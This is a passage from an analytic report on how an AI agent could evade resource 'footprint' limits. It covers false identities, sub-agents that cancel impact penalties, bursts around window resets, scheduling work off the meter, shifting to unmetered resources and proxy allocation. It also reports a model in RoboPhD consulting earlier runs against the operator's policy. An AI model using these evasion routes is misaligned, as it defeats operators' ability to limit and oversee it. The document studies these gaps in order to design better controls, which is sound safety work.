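In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A remote participant can try to tell real identities apart by giving each one a task that uses up resources, such as a calculation to finish within a minute. But a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as about ρ identities. Unless everyone has to do the task at the same moment, that party can also reuse the same machines to pass as any number. Letting existing identities vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because a large enough group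 of false identities can vouch for more.

For a footprint rule, these tests are weakest against the agents the operator most needs to catch, because an agent that has gathered a lot of computing power can most easily pass as many separate users.

A cloud provider is a central authority for its own customers, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out checks on their identity documents or payment details. The result would apply to a group of providers with no shared registry. Even a good registry only shows who opened an account, and that person may not be the one directing the work done on it.

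Researchers study false-name-proof mechanisms, in which no participant gains by taking part under several names, because such rules work without identifying anyone. Many sensible rules are not false-name-proof. Suppose a provider auctions two GPUs. One bidder would pay 100 for the pair and nothing for a single GPU, while an agent values the pair at only 80. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a standard design, the winning bids are the combination with the highest total, and each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others. If the agent bids honestly, it loses. If it instead bids 100 for one GPU under one name and 100 for the other under a second name, it wins both and pays nothing, because if either name withdrew, the best total for the remaining bidders would still be 100.

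*The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) proves that no auction for bundles of goods can be false-name-proof and always give the goods to those who value them most. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies elections in which people can vote more than once. When extra votes are free, every false-name-proof rule is unresponsive to what voters want. When each extra vote has a cost and there are two options, the best such rule almost always picks the majority's choice once there are enough voters. The result for the example agent also depended on cost, specifically whether an extra account cost more than 32.8 a day.

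### A penalty that the agent carries with it

Sub-agents can also undermine a penalty inside the agent's own objective, even though such a penalty might seem to avoid the problem of linking accounts because it belongs to the agent and not to an account.

The best-known example is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed to limit the harm done by a badly specified goal. The designer adds a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most of auxiliary reward i that the agent can expect to collect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

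Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus a multiple of the scaled penalty. Resources help with many goals, so acquiring them changes many of the Qᵢ at once. The penalty can therefore discourage growing resource use without anyone counting GPU-hours. It counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes being shut down has gained ability, and designers want to penalise that.

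In small grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner. The agent could only move or stand still, so it could not build another agent.

The term Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the baseline against which the penalty measures change. Turner and colleagues considered several baselines, including an inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under that baseline, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away to bring the world back to the baseline. They preferred the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now. The robot is then penalized only once for saving the vase, and never for doing nothing.

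### How a sub-agent makes the penalty vanish

Armstrong used that last property to argue against the penalty. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a grid world where a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could achieve that.

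The robot has parts nearby for building a second robot. It assembles everything except the legs, which doesn't change its own quickest route to the red button, so it incurs no penalty. It then programs the second robot to stand still for two turns and afterwards pursue the original goal by any means, which also leaves the route unchanged. Finally, it attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. The penalty is still zero, because the first robot could still walk straight to the red button and the second will be standing still while the first sets off.

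From then on, the first robot does nothing (∅) at every step, so each term of the penalty becomes |Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, which is zero whatever state the world is in. Meanwhile the second robot pursues the goal with no penalty. The example agent could do something similar if its only restraint were a penalty of this kind. It could start another program in a way that barely changed its own Qᵢ values, then sit idle while that program rented computing without limit.

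A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in Armstrong's series, objected that nobody should use the bare stepwise baseline, because it misses delayed effects even when there are no sub-agents. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With their usual discounting, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though that act determines whether the agent survives.

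Their remedy is a rollout, which simulates the agent doing nothing for several further steps and compares the results. In the switch example, the agent is running in one simulated future and no longer running in the other, so the penalty is large. The commenter argued that rollouts can catch sub-agents too. If the agent builds one and then does nothing, the rollout shows what the sub-agent does. Designers would not have to define what a sub-agent is, only choose auxiliary goals that any sub-agent would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before its creation.

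Armstrong replied that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an ordinary inaction baseline from the moment the sub-agent exists. The penalty was meant to keep the agent from gaining the power to do certain things, but the sub-agent only has to avoid doing them. In his original example, the sub-agent may gain the ability to teleport but may not press the red button. He added that a positive penalty for building a sub-agent isn't enough to prevent it. Designers will set the penalty low enough to let the agent do something useful, and building a sub-agent may be the useful plan with the lowest penalty.

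The reply in the comments defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which the sub-agent has no restrictions. But the agent can still turn a limit on power into a much weaker limit on behaviour. The weaker limit is a poor fit for a footprint rule, because an operator who wants to limit accounts and money wants to limit what a system could do with them, before it does it.

Armstrong found two limits to the trick. First, the agent has to give up some control. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, that robot's position would count towards the agent's own ability, and the penalty would return. Second, sub-agents help an agent evade a penalty on gaining power, but generally not a penalty on losing it. A robot that gives away its only legs can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalised for the loss unless it can still direct the robot that has them.

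Adding the sub-agent's power to the agent's own would close the gap, but the designers would then need to define what counts as a sub-agent and what it could have done. In Armstrong's example, the agent sets a boulder rolling past the red button. It is unclear what it would mean for the boulder to have turned towards the button, and a robot with a fixed program may be no freer to turn than the boulder.

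### What it costs to count everyone

Penalties that don't refer to the agent avoid this problem. One example is Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which compares millions or billions of facts about the world. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that a sub-agent doesn't help the agent evade this penalty, as long as the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. If the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange change, the penalty is the same whether the agent or its sub-agent changed them. Under the bare stepwise baseline, however, even this penalty disappears once the agent does nothing.

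A footprint rule can use the same idea by counting all the computing on a cluster, whoever uses it. Suppose the operator stops the example agent whenever the cluster's total exceeds 400 GPU-hours in a day, and other people normally use 300. That normally leaves 100 GPU-hours for the agent, and splitting its work across ten accounts doesn't give it any more.

This rule removes a reason to open more accounts, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people, because the more they use, the less it can use. If they use 350 hours one day, the agent can use only 50, and its net value falls from 150 to about 116. It would gain about 34 by keeping them to their usual 300, perhaps by delaying their jobs or talking them out of running them.

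Comparing the total with what others would have used without the agent reduces this problem. The extra 50 hours would no longer count against the agent if they were unrelated to it. They would still count if people used them to follow up something the agent had published, so it would have a reason to publish less or to hinder the follow-up work. The operator also needs to estimate what would have happened without the agent, which no meter can measure directly. Turner and colleagues wanted the stepwise baseline partly to allow for such reactions by other people.

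A similar dispute arose in the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. One commenter considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the penalty would depend only on how achievable the auxiliary goals are. The commenter warned that this would give the agent an incentive to stop humans from becoming too good at those goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish humans from sub-agents. Another commenter thought the change might be a decent idea if the agent can observe only part of the world, but neither of them tested it.

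### Would an AI trust its own offspring?

Creating a sub-agent may be risky for the agent as well. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this risk would keep a highly intelligent AI from creating a more powerful one. If people can't be sure of controlling an AI more powerful than themselves, the AI has the same problem with its own creation.

Gans models an economy without property rights, in which a stronger party can take everything from a weaker one. An AI in this economy has the goal of making paperclips and no strength of its own. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Once switched on, that specialist would take everything it could, including the paperclip AI's resources, and spend it on becoming stronger. The paperclip AI would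 then make no paperclips, whereas it would make some without the specialist, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it applies to few of the ways to split activity. An agent that opens a second account has not created another agent. A copy with the same goal may have no conflict of interest with the original, at least if the goal is to get a text translated rather than to get credit for translating it. A sub-agent that can use only 100 GPU-hours a day may be too weak to take any resources. In Gans's model, the paperclip AI does switch on research specialists, because it can withhold resources from them. An AI could build up a large footprint using only helpers like these.

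The argument is strongest against Armstrong's sub-agent, which escapes the penalty only if the agent gives up control of it. Whether the agent would take that risk depends on how reliably it can write its own goal into another program. Gans argues that even an offspring built to serve its parent could never be certain that its work was done, so it might keep gathering power and refuse to switch itself off. He accepts that his result would fail if an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goals, and he leaves that possibility open.

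Suppose sub-agents raise the example agent's net value from 150 to 200 a day if they stay loyal, and reduce it to nothing if they turn on it. The agent does better on average by creating them if the chance of betrayal is below 25 per cent, so only a higher risk would deter it. In Gans's model, that chance is in effect 100 per cent.

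## Spreading activity over time windows

An agent with a single account and no sub-agents can also get more out of a limit by choosing when to use its hours. How much it gains depends on how the operator adds up use over time.

### Bursts around midnight

The example rule has a fixed window, so the count returns to zero every midnight. If the agent can rent 100 GPUs at once, it can use 100 GPU-hours between 11 p.m. and midnight and another 100 between midnight and 1 a.m. It has then used 200 GPU-hours in two hours without setting off the trigger. Appwrite, a software company, describes the same weakness in limits on web requests, where a client can get up to twice the allowed number of requests accepted in a few seconds.

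Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. An operator who only wants to cap the monthly bill loses nothing, because the two days together still contain at most 200 hours. But suppose the operator chose 100 hours as the most the agent should do before a person checks its work, and someone checks every morning at nine. The agent can then do twice that much between checks. The excess matters less over longer periods. Any seven-day period overlaps at most eight calendar days, so the agent can use at most 800 hours in it, compared with the 700 the operator probably intended.

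With a sliding window, the operator adds up the previous 24 hours at every moment instead of resetting the count at midnight, so no 24-hour stretch can contain more than 100. The agent can still work in bursts. Tony Finch points out on his blog dotat.at (2026) that a sliding window allows new requests as old ones age out, so a client that starts with a burst can burst again in every later window. The example agent could use all its hours between noon and 1 p.m. every day, and the 25 hours from noon one day to 1 p.m. the next would contain 200.

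An exact sliding window needs a record of the time of each use, which takes a lot of resources for a large service. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes a less demanding version built by the network company Cloudflare. It keeps only the totals for the current and previous periods and assumes that the client's use was spread evenly over the previous period. For example, if a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the estimate for the last 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. In a check on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked only 0.003 per cent of requests. Three sources got through while over their limit, each by less than 15 per cent.

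Probably few of those sources were timing their requests to exploit the approximation. An optimiser that did so could exceed the limit by much more. Suppose the example agent does nothing on the first day, then uses 100 hours between 11 p.m. and midnight on the second. The estimate treats those hours as spread evenly over the whole second day. By 11 p.m. on the third day, only one twenty-fourth of them still counts, so the agent can have used nearly 96 more, for a true total of almost 196 in 24 hours.

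### Token buckets

A token bucket gains tokens at a steady rate until it is full. In *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, sending data packets uses up tokens, and a packet conforms to the limit only if the bucket holds enough tokens for its size. For the example agent, each token allows one GPU-hour, and the bucket gains r tokens a day and holds at most b.

At the start of any stretch of t days the bucket contains at most b tokens, and it gains at most rt more before the end. So the agent's use in that stretch cannot exceed

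b + rt.

*Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) made this bound part of an internet standard, which requires a sender's traffic to stay within it over time periods of any length.

Replacing a limit of 100 hours a day with a bucket of b = 100 and r = 100 does not help much, because the agent can still use 200 hours in some 24-hour stretches. With b = 20 and r = 80, it can use at most 100 hours in any 24-hour stretch and about 27 in any two-hour stretch, but its sustained use falls to 80 hours a day. A smaller bucket also interferes with legitimate work that arrives in bursts.

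*General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) adds a peak rate to the description of a sender's traffic. The equivalent for computing is a cap on how many GPUs the agent runs at once. With a cap of 10 GPUs, the midnight burst of 200 GPU-hours would take 20 hours instead of two.

Operators can also combine limits over windows of different lengths. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes a standard way for a web server to tell clients how much of their quota is left. One of its examples combines a limit of 100 requests a minute with a limit of 1,000 a day. The first alone would allow 144,000 requests a day, and the second alone would allow all 1,000 in the same second. The proposal lets clients use their whole quota and then wait.

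None of these rules bounds the total. An agent that uses 100 GPU-hours every day uses 36,500 in a year.

### Why a daily limit lets stocks grow

Computing in use is a flow, measured per unit of time, and the agent cannot save today's unused hours for tomorrow. Money, accounts, running copies and stored results are stocks, which last until something removes them. What the agent adds each day builds on what it has left from earlier days, so a daily limit on additions only slows the growth of a stock.

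Suppose the operator lets the agent open one new account a day. The example agent stops at four accounts, which it reaches on the fourth day. If computing were free, it would keep opening more, and after 30 days it could use 3,000 GPU-hours a day. Copies can multiply even faster. If each copy may start one new copy a day, the number doubles daily, so one copy becomes 1,024 in ten days without any copy exceeding its limit.

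A spending limit doesn't stop an agent's balance from growing. An agent that earns $80 a day and spends $50, the most its limit allows, has an extra $900 after 30 days. It can't spend that money while the limit covers all its purchases, but it can once the operator raises the limit or the agent finds something to buy that the limit doesn't cover.

An agent can exceed the intent of a daily computing limit by saving its progress and continuing the next day. With a limit of 100 GPU-hours a day, it can finish a 3,000 GPU-hour calculation in 30 days. If the operator was worried about the finished product, such as a more capable model, the limit has only delayed it by a month. An agent that cared only about today's results would have no reason to save its progress, but few useful projects can be finished in a day.

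To limit a stock, the operator has to cap the stock itself, for instance by allowing at most three open accounts at any moment. Polli and colleagues include a unit of this kind, the number of simultaneous requests, alongside counts of requests and bytes. The agent will tend to settle just below this cap too, but it can't get past it by waiting.

### Lifetime budgets and what resets them

A budget with no time window does limit the total. In one example from Polli and colleagues, a client has 999 requests left and no time window applies to them. *RSIGym* also used a budget of this kind, giving each agent $500 for a run. If the example agent's operator allows it 3,000 GPU-hours over its whole lifetime, the agent can't get more by changing when it uses them.

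The operator then has to decide what counts as the same agent. If the counter is tied to a process, it returns to zero whenever the process restarts, and an agent that has saved its notes can continue for another 3,000 hours. Starting a new instance has the same effect. Crashes and software updates also cause restarts, so the agent can benefit from a reset it didn't cause.

An agent can gain a lot from a reset. On a 60-day project, the example agent's best plan with 3,000 hours is to use 50 hours a day, for a net value of about 116 a day. One reset would let it use 100 hours a day and raise the net value to 150 a day, a gain of about 2,000 over the whole project.

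Setting one budget for the whole project prevents an agent from getting more by spreading its work over several time windows. In Kirgis and colleagues' second set-up, the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, but each restart drew on what was left of the same $3,000. Somebody must still decide whether a follow-up task counts as a new project, and an agent that proposes its own tasks may influence that decision.

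A lifetime budget also needs a permanent record. The rate limiter Finch describes on dotat.at deletes its record of any client that has been idle for long enough, and gives unknown clients a full allowance. This is harmless under a time-window limit, because an idle client would have regained its full allowance anyway. Under a lifetime budget, deleting the record would give the client its whole budget again.

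Finally, a lifetime budget eventually stops even a modest agent. At 10 GPU-hours a day, 3,000 hours last 300 days.

### Decaying sums

A decaying sum is a compromise between a window and a lifetime budget, because old use counts for less and less but never drops out all at once. Let x(d) be the agent's use on day d, and let the operator carry over 0.9 of the previous day's total:

S(d) = 0.9 × S(d − 1) + x(d).

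The trigger fires when S exceeds 100. If the agent uses the same amount x every day, S approaches x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, so the most it can use steadily without firing the trigger is 10 GPU-hours a day. After a long idle period, the agent can use 100 GPU-hours in one day, but the next day 90 of them still count and only 10 are available. A week after the burst, if the agent has used nothing since, about 48 still count.

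This rule is far stricter than a daily limit with the same threshold of 100. At 10 hours a day, the example agent's net value is about 58, compared with 150. To allow a steady 100 hours a day, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 1,000, and the agent could then use 1,000 hours in a single day after a long idle period. In general, if the operator carries over a fraction ρ, the largest one-day burst is 1/(1 − ρ) times the steady rate, so a larger ρ permits larger bursts for the same steady use. With a token bucket, the operator can set the burst size and the steady rate separately.

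dotat.at compares limiters with linear and exponential memory for web requests and finds that they smooth a busy client's behaviour in the same way.

The next table shows the most the agent can use in any period of each length, assuming it can rent any number of GPUs. The figures for the calendar-day limit and the decaying sum account for a period that starts just before midnight.

| Rule | Any 2 hours | Any 24 hours | Any 30 days | Any 365 days |
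|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per calendar day | 200 | 200 | 3,100 | 36,600 |
| 100 per sliding 24 hours | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 36,500 |
| Token bucket, b = 20, r = 80 a day | 27 | 100 | 2,420 | 29,220 |
| Decaying sum, 0.9 carried over, threshold 100 | 110 | 110 | 400 | 3,750 |
| Lifetime budget of 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The lifetime budget is the only rule here whose bound stops growing, but it is by far the worst at preventing bursts. An operator worried about both long-term growth and bursts could combine it with a token bucket. The decaying sum allows little use in a year mainly because its steady rate is low, but at 10 hours a day the agent would still use 36,500 over ten years. Catching this slow growth requires a different tool, such as a cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small excesses over an expected level.

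### Effects that arrive after the reading

All these rules add up use that has already happened. Suppose the agent spends two GPU-hours writing a program and scheduling it to use 500 GPU-hours a week later, on an account that the operator's meter does not cover. The meter shows two GPU-hours today, and the program will still run even if the operator stops the agent tomorrow.

Impact penalties with the stepwise inaction baseline have the same problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Just after the action, the vase is still intact. By the time it reaches the end of the belt and breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

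Krakovna and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, use inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more. If the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the future that follows but not in the one without that action, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase there. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give step k a weight of γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

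The same idea could apply to a footprint. Let F₁(k) be the computing used k days from now if the agent takes an action and then does nothing, and let F₀(k) be the computing used if it does not take the action. The charge for the action would be

Σₖ γᵏ [F₁(k) − F₀(k)].

With γ = 0.9, the program that uses 500 hours seven days from now adds about 239 to today's charge. A single comparison five days ahead would add nothing. If the agent schedules the program for 60 days from now, it adds less than 1, so the weighting gives the agent a reason to wait. Raising γ to 0.99 increases that amount to about 274, but the operator then has to predict the agent's effects much further ahead.

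Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in small grid worlds. In one, several versions of the penalty with the ordinary inaction baseline led the agent to save a vase for a reward and then put it back on the belt, as Turner and colleagues had feared. No version did so with the stepwise baseline and rollouts. However, the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, which an operator watching a cloud service would not have. The method for computing rollouts also assumed a world without chance events, so the tests include no stepwise result for a grid world in which the agent can disable its off switch, where delayed effects matter most.

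Rollouts can also penalize an agent too heavily, because they assume that it will never act again. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent deciding whether to jump can't plan its landing in such a simulation. The paper also discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the wind would then knock over a vase, the penalty includes the vase even if the agent closes the door behind it. Similarly, if the example agent rents a machine every morning and gives it up every evening, the rollout treats each morning's rental as permanent.

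Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating, for example, the agent's current policy instead of inaction. That would fix the shopping example, but it suits a stop rule less well, because the operator may actually bring about the future in which the agent does nothing more. If the agent planned to give up the machine in the evening, only one day of use would count against it, although the machine would keep running if the operator stopped the agent at noon.

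Doing nothing is sometimes harmful. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. A footprint penalty has the same flaw. If an agent looks after a program that would fill the whole cluster when left alone, both simulated futures contain a full cluster, so the agent can add its own jobs without penalty.

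Lindner and colleagues describe another problem in chaotic environments, where almost any action changes the future a great deal. A large penalty then prevents the agent from doing anything, while a small one may allow harmful effects as well as harmless ones.

The operator can avoid much of this prediction for scheduled computing by counting the 500 hours on the day the agent books them. This works if the agent books through a system the operator can see, which it did not do in the example.

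### Air pollution on unmonitored days

If a meter runs only part of the time, an agent that knows the schedule can also shift its activity to times when the meter is off. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied how people respond to such a schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits particles in outdoor air and penalises counties that exceed the limits. Measuring daily costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with about $21,000 for measuring every sixth day, so the agency lets many sites follow the six-day schedule. It publishes the dates a year ahead.

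To measure pollution on the other five days, Zou used data from a satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning and records how much airborne particles dim the sunlight. He compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites in 563 counties. Particle levels were 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

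The schedule probably explains the difference, since nothing else is likely to follow the same six-day cycle. Zou's further checks support this, as he found no such difference around sites that measured every day or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. Where sites closed, a difference of about 2.1 per cent disappeared, even though the official calendar continued.

The difference was larger than average, at more than 7 per cent, when a county's reading for the previous month had been above the annual standard. Zou detected no difference when recent readings were far below the standard. This fits the shadow price explanation, because a county well within the limit gains nothing from a lower reading.

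After the closures, pollution rose on what would have been monitored days and barely changed on the others. So polluters had mostly been cutting back on monitored days, and there is little sign that they moved the activity to unmonitored ones. Local governments may have helped coordinate the cutbacks. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings that asked residents to do things like drive less, and found that they were about 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day.

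More frequent measurement seemed to reduce the problem. At sites that measured every third day, the difference was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. Zou cautions that this schedule can still be gamed, because he found a response at those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

These results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be for an AI system. A county contains many polluters who cannot all change their output overnight, and Zou found larger differences where local industry had room to adjust, such as wood-product plants that often run below capacity. The example agent can freely change its use at midnight. If the provider measured only every sixth day, the agent could use 100 GPU-hours on that day and 400 on each of the others. It would average 350 a day, but every reading would be 100.

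The party being measured may also choose when measurements are missing. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for pollution monitors that failed to record on days when local governments had forecast bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, where people already suspected a deliberate shutdown, the sampling rate was 33 per cent lower on such days. They found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas, among more than 1,300 monitors across the country. A stop rule that treats a missing reading as zero would reward an agent for preventing readings when its resource use is high.

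## Shifting to resources that are not measured

Even a continuous meter can miss some resources. Suppose the provider correctly adds up the example agent's GPU-hours across all accounts and at all hours, but nobody counts its use of ordinary processors (CPUs). CPUs are slower for most AI work, but the agent can move some of its work to them without adding to the total that the operator sees.

### How a limit makes substitutes worth buying

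Suppose a CPU-hour does half as much of the agent's work as a GPU-hour and costs it 0.3. If the agent uses x GPU-hours and y CPU-hours in a day, its net value is

V(x, y) = 20√(x + 0.5y) − 0.5x − 0.3y.

With no limit, the agent doesn't use CPUs, because a GPU-hour's worth of work costs 0.6 on CPUs and only 0.5 on a GPU. At the limit of 100 GPU-hours, however, another GPU-hour's worth of work would be worth 1 to the agent (the price of 0.5 plus the shadow price of 0.5), so it gains by buying any substitute that costs less than 1. It adds CPU-hours until another GPU-hour's worth of work is worth only 0.6, which happens when it is doing (10/0.6)², or about 278, GPU-hours' worth in total.

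| Limit on GPU-hours | GPU-hours used | CPU-hours used | Work done, in GPU-hours | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 400 | 200.0 |
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 196.4 |
| 200 | 200 | 156 | 278 | 186.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 356 | 278 | 176.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 506 | 278 | 169.2 |

Once the limit is below 278, lowering it further does not reduce the agent's work, because the agent replaces each lost GPU-hour with two CPU-hours. A limit of 100 therefore cuts the work only from 400 to 278. It also raises the total machine-hours of both kinds from 400 to 456, which is worse than no limit for an operator who wants the agent to occupy fewer machines.

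A limit on one resource can also limit unmeasured resources that are useful only in combination with it. If every GPU-hour needs ten gigabytes of network traffic, and the traffic is useless without the GPU, then a limit of 100 GPU-hours also limits useful traffic to 1,000 gigabytes. So the best resource to meter is one that the agent needs for everything it does and cannot replace. GPU-hours may be close to that for training a large model, but they are a poor choice for a job that runs almost as well on CPUs.

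### Paying for one task out of several

Employers have a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but may be able to measure only some of them. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each of n tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer observes k signals, possibly far fewer than n, and pays αᵢ per unit of signal i on top of a fixed wage. If μᵢ(t) is the expected value of signal i, the worker chooses t to maximise

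α₁μ₁(t) + … + αₖμₖ(t) − C(t).

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so raising the pay for one task draws effort away from the others. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. The best contract may even be a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance.

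A footprint rule penalises a measured input rather than rewarding a measured task, so the agent uses more of the unmeasured inputs. A worker's tasks compete for attention, whereas the example agent's inputs compete because a CPU-hour becomes more valuable to it when it has fewer GPU-hours. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual definitions for tasks, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

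The warning about strong incentives also applies if the operator replaces the limit with a charge p on every GPU-hour. A charge of 0.1 reduces the agent's work from 400 GPU-hours to 278. Any higher charge makes GPUs a worse option for the agent than CPUs, so it switches to 556 CPU-hours and uses no GPUs. A charge of 0.5 would reduce an agent with no substitute for GPUs to 100 GPU-hours. With CPUs available, measured GPU use falls to zero, but the agent still does 278 GPU-hours' worth of work, the same as under the charge of 0.1.

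Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by making competing tasks less attractive. If the operator can raise the price of a CPU-hour from 0.3 to 0.5, a GPU-hour's worth of work on CPUs costs 1, and the agent no longer gains from using CPUs to get around the limit of 100 GPU-hours. They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An operator could similarly give one agent a strict limit and only resources the operator can meter, and leave the remaining work to a second agent under closer supervision.

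*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their result to AI alignment, where it describes the structure of the performance metric as uniquely transparent. This matters for a footprint rule because an agent that can identify the resources the rule counts can also identify the ones it leaves out.

### Three gaps in a meter

The CPUs in the example are missing from the operator's list. The operator can add a meter for them, but has to think of them first.

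An agent can also get another system to use a listed resource on its behalf. Suppose it asks a shared simulation service to run a job, and the service uses 50 GPU-hours. The provider meters those hours correctly but records them under the service's name. Unlike a sub-agent, the service may have existed long before the agent and may serve everyone.

Finally, a resource may be on the list but come from a source that the meter doesn't cover. A GPU rented from another company does the same work as one from the operator's provider, but the provider has no record of it.

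*Resource constraint thresholds*, from the makers of the operating system QNX, describes two of these gaps in one of the system's own limits. The limit stops ordinary programs from taking more memory once free memory falls too low. It does not reserve other resources that can run out, such as process IDs, or restrict "allocations by proxy", in which a program gets the system's core or one of its servers to allocate memory for it. Applying the same limit to those servers would be dangerous, because essential services depend on them when memory is short.

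QNX addresses this by sending each server a client's restricted status along with its request. The server then restricts itself while it handles a restricted program's request. If memory is too low, the server normally returns an error, as it would if there were none left. This works only if every server that allocates resources for others follows the rule, and QNX leaves each server responsible for doing so. For an AI agent, the shared simulation service would have to check the agent's allowance before starting the job. A single operating system can mark every request that passes through it, but separate companies running web services would first have to agree on a marker and trust one another to respect it.

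### Free judging and free time in RoboPhD

Several resources went uncounted in RoboPhD, the system that evolves question-answering programs to fit a cost target. Borthwick followed the benchmark's convention and counted only what a program spent on its own calls to language models. But in the literature-search task, a separate judge model scores about 73 per cent of the questions by reading the evidence a program submits for each paper. Borthwick paid for that reading, and it was not included in the program's measured cost.

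In an early run, RoboPhD found that submitting more evidence raised its score. The evidence grew to an average of 1,257 characters a paper, with a 90th percentile of about 4,700. Borthwick then introduced the cap of 2,500 characters, told the model about it and visibly cut off anything longer. In the next comparable run, the average was 840 and the 90th percentile was about 2,400, where the program now cut off its own evidence. The cap applies to each paper, so the cost of judging can still grow with the number of papers a program submits.

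Using time also carried no penalty within the limit. Borthwick allowed 30 minutes a question and told the model that he didn't expect this limit to matter. It then wrote programs that made repeated slow calls to the search service, and one of them lost 21 points to timeouts. He deleted the reassurance and kept the limit. The model had used time freely, as he had implied it could, and overran the limit rather than finding a way round it.

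A similar problem arose with the sessions in which the model rewrites a program. Each had a limit of 60 minutes, which Borthwick had left out of the instructions because earlier sessions averaged between 8 and 25 minutes. In the first run with Claude Opus 5, the first ten sessions averaged 38 minutes, and one hit the limit and crashed the run. Borthwick then added a line stating the limit, and the remaining sessions averaged 10 minutes, so the model did not simply use all the time it was allowed. It may have kept sessions short to avoid another crash, or later sessions may have had less to do.

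These episodes support a weaker claim than the one in the worked example. They show an optimiser using free resources heavily, but not that the cost target pushed it towards them. One program, for example, makes two cheap model calls per question and does everything in between with free searches, at a total cost of 0.6 cents. Removing its 3.3-cent target would not have changed this apparent substitution, because the program had plenty of money left and its shadow price was therefore zero. It probably searched so much because searching was useful and free.

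In early work, the model also consulted the results of previous runs, against Borthwick's policy. He then restricted it to data from the current run.

### The budget bypass in RSIGym

RSIGym, the environment in which six agents had $500 a run to improve a smaller model, had a more comprehensive meter. Meng and colleagues gave each run a single key that carried its permissions and its budget. Five services did all the expensive work, such as training and testing models. Each service checked the key with a shared authorisation service before acting on a request, and reported the cost afterwards. The authorisation service kept an itemised record that didn't depend on the agent's account of its spending. When the budget ran out, even training already under way stopped.

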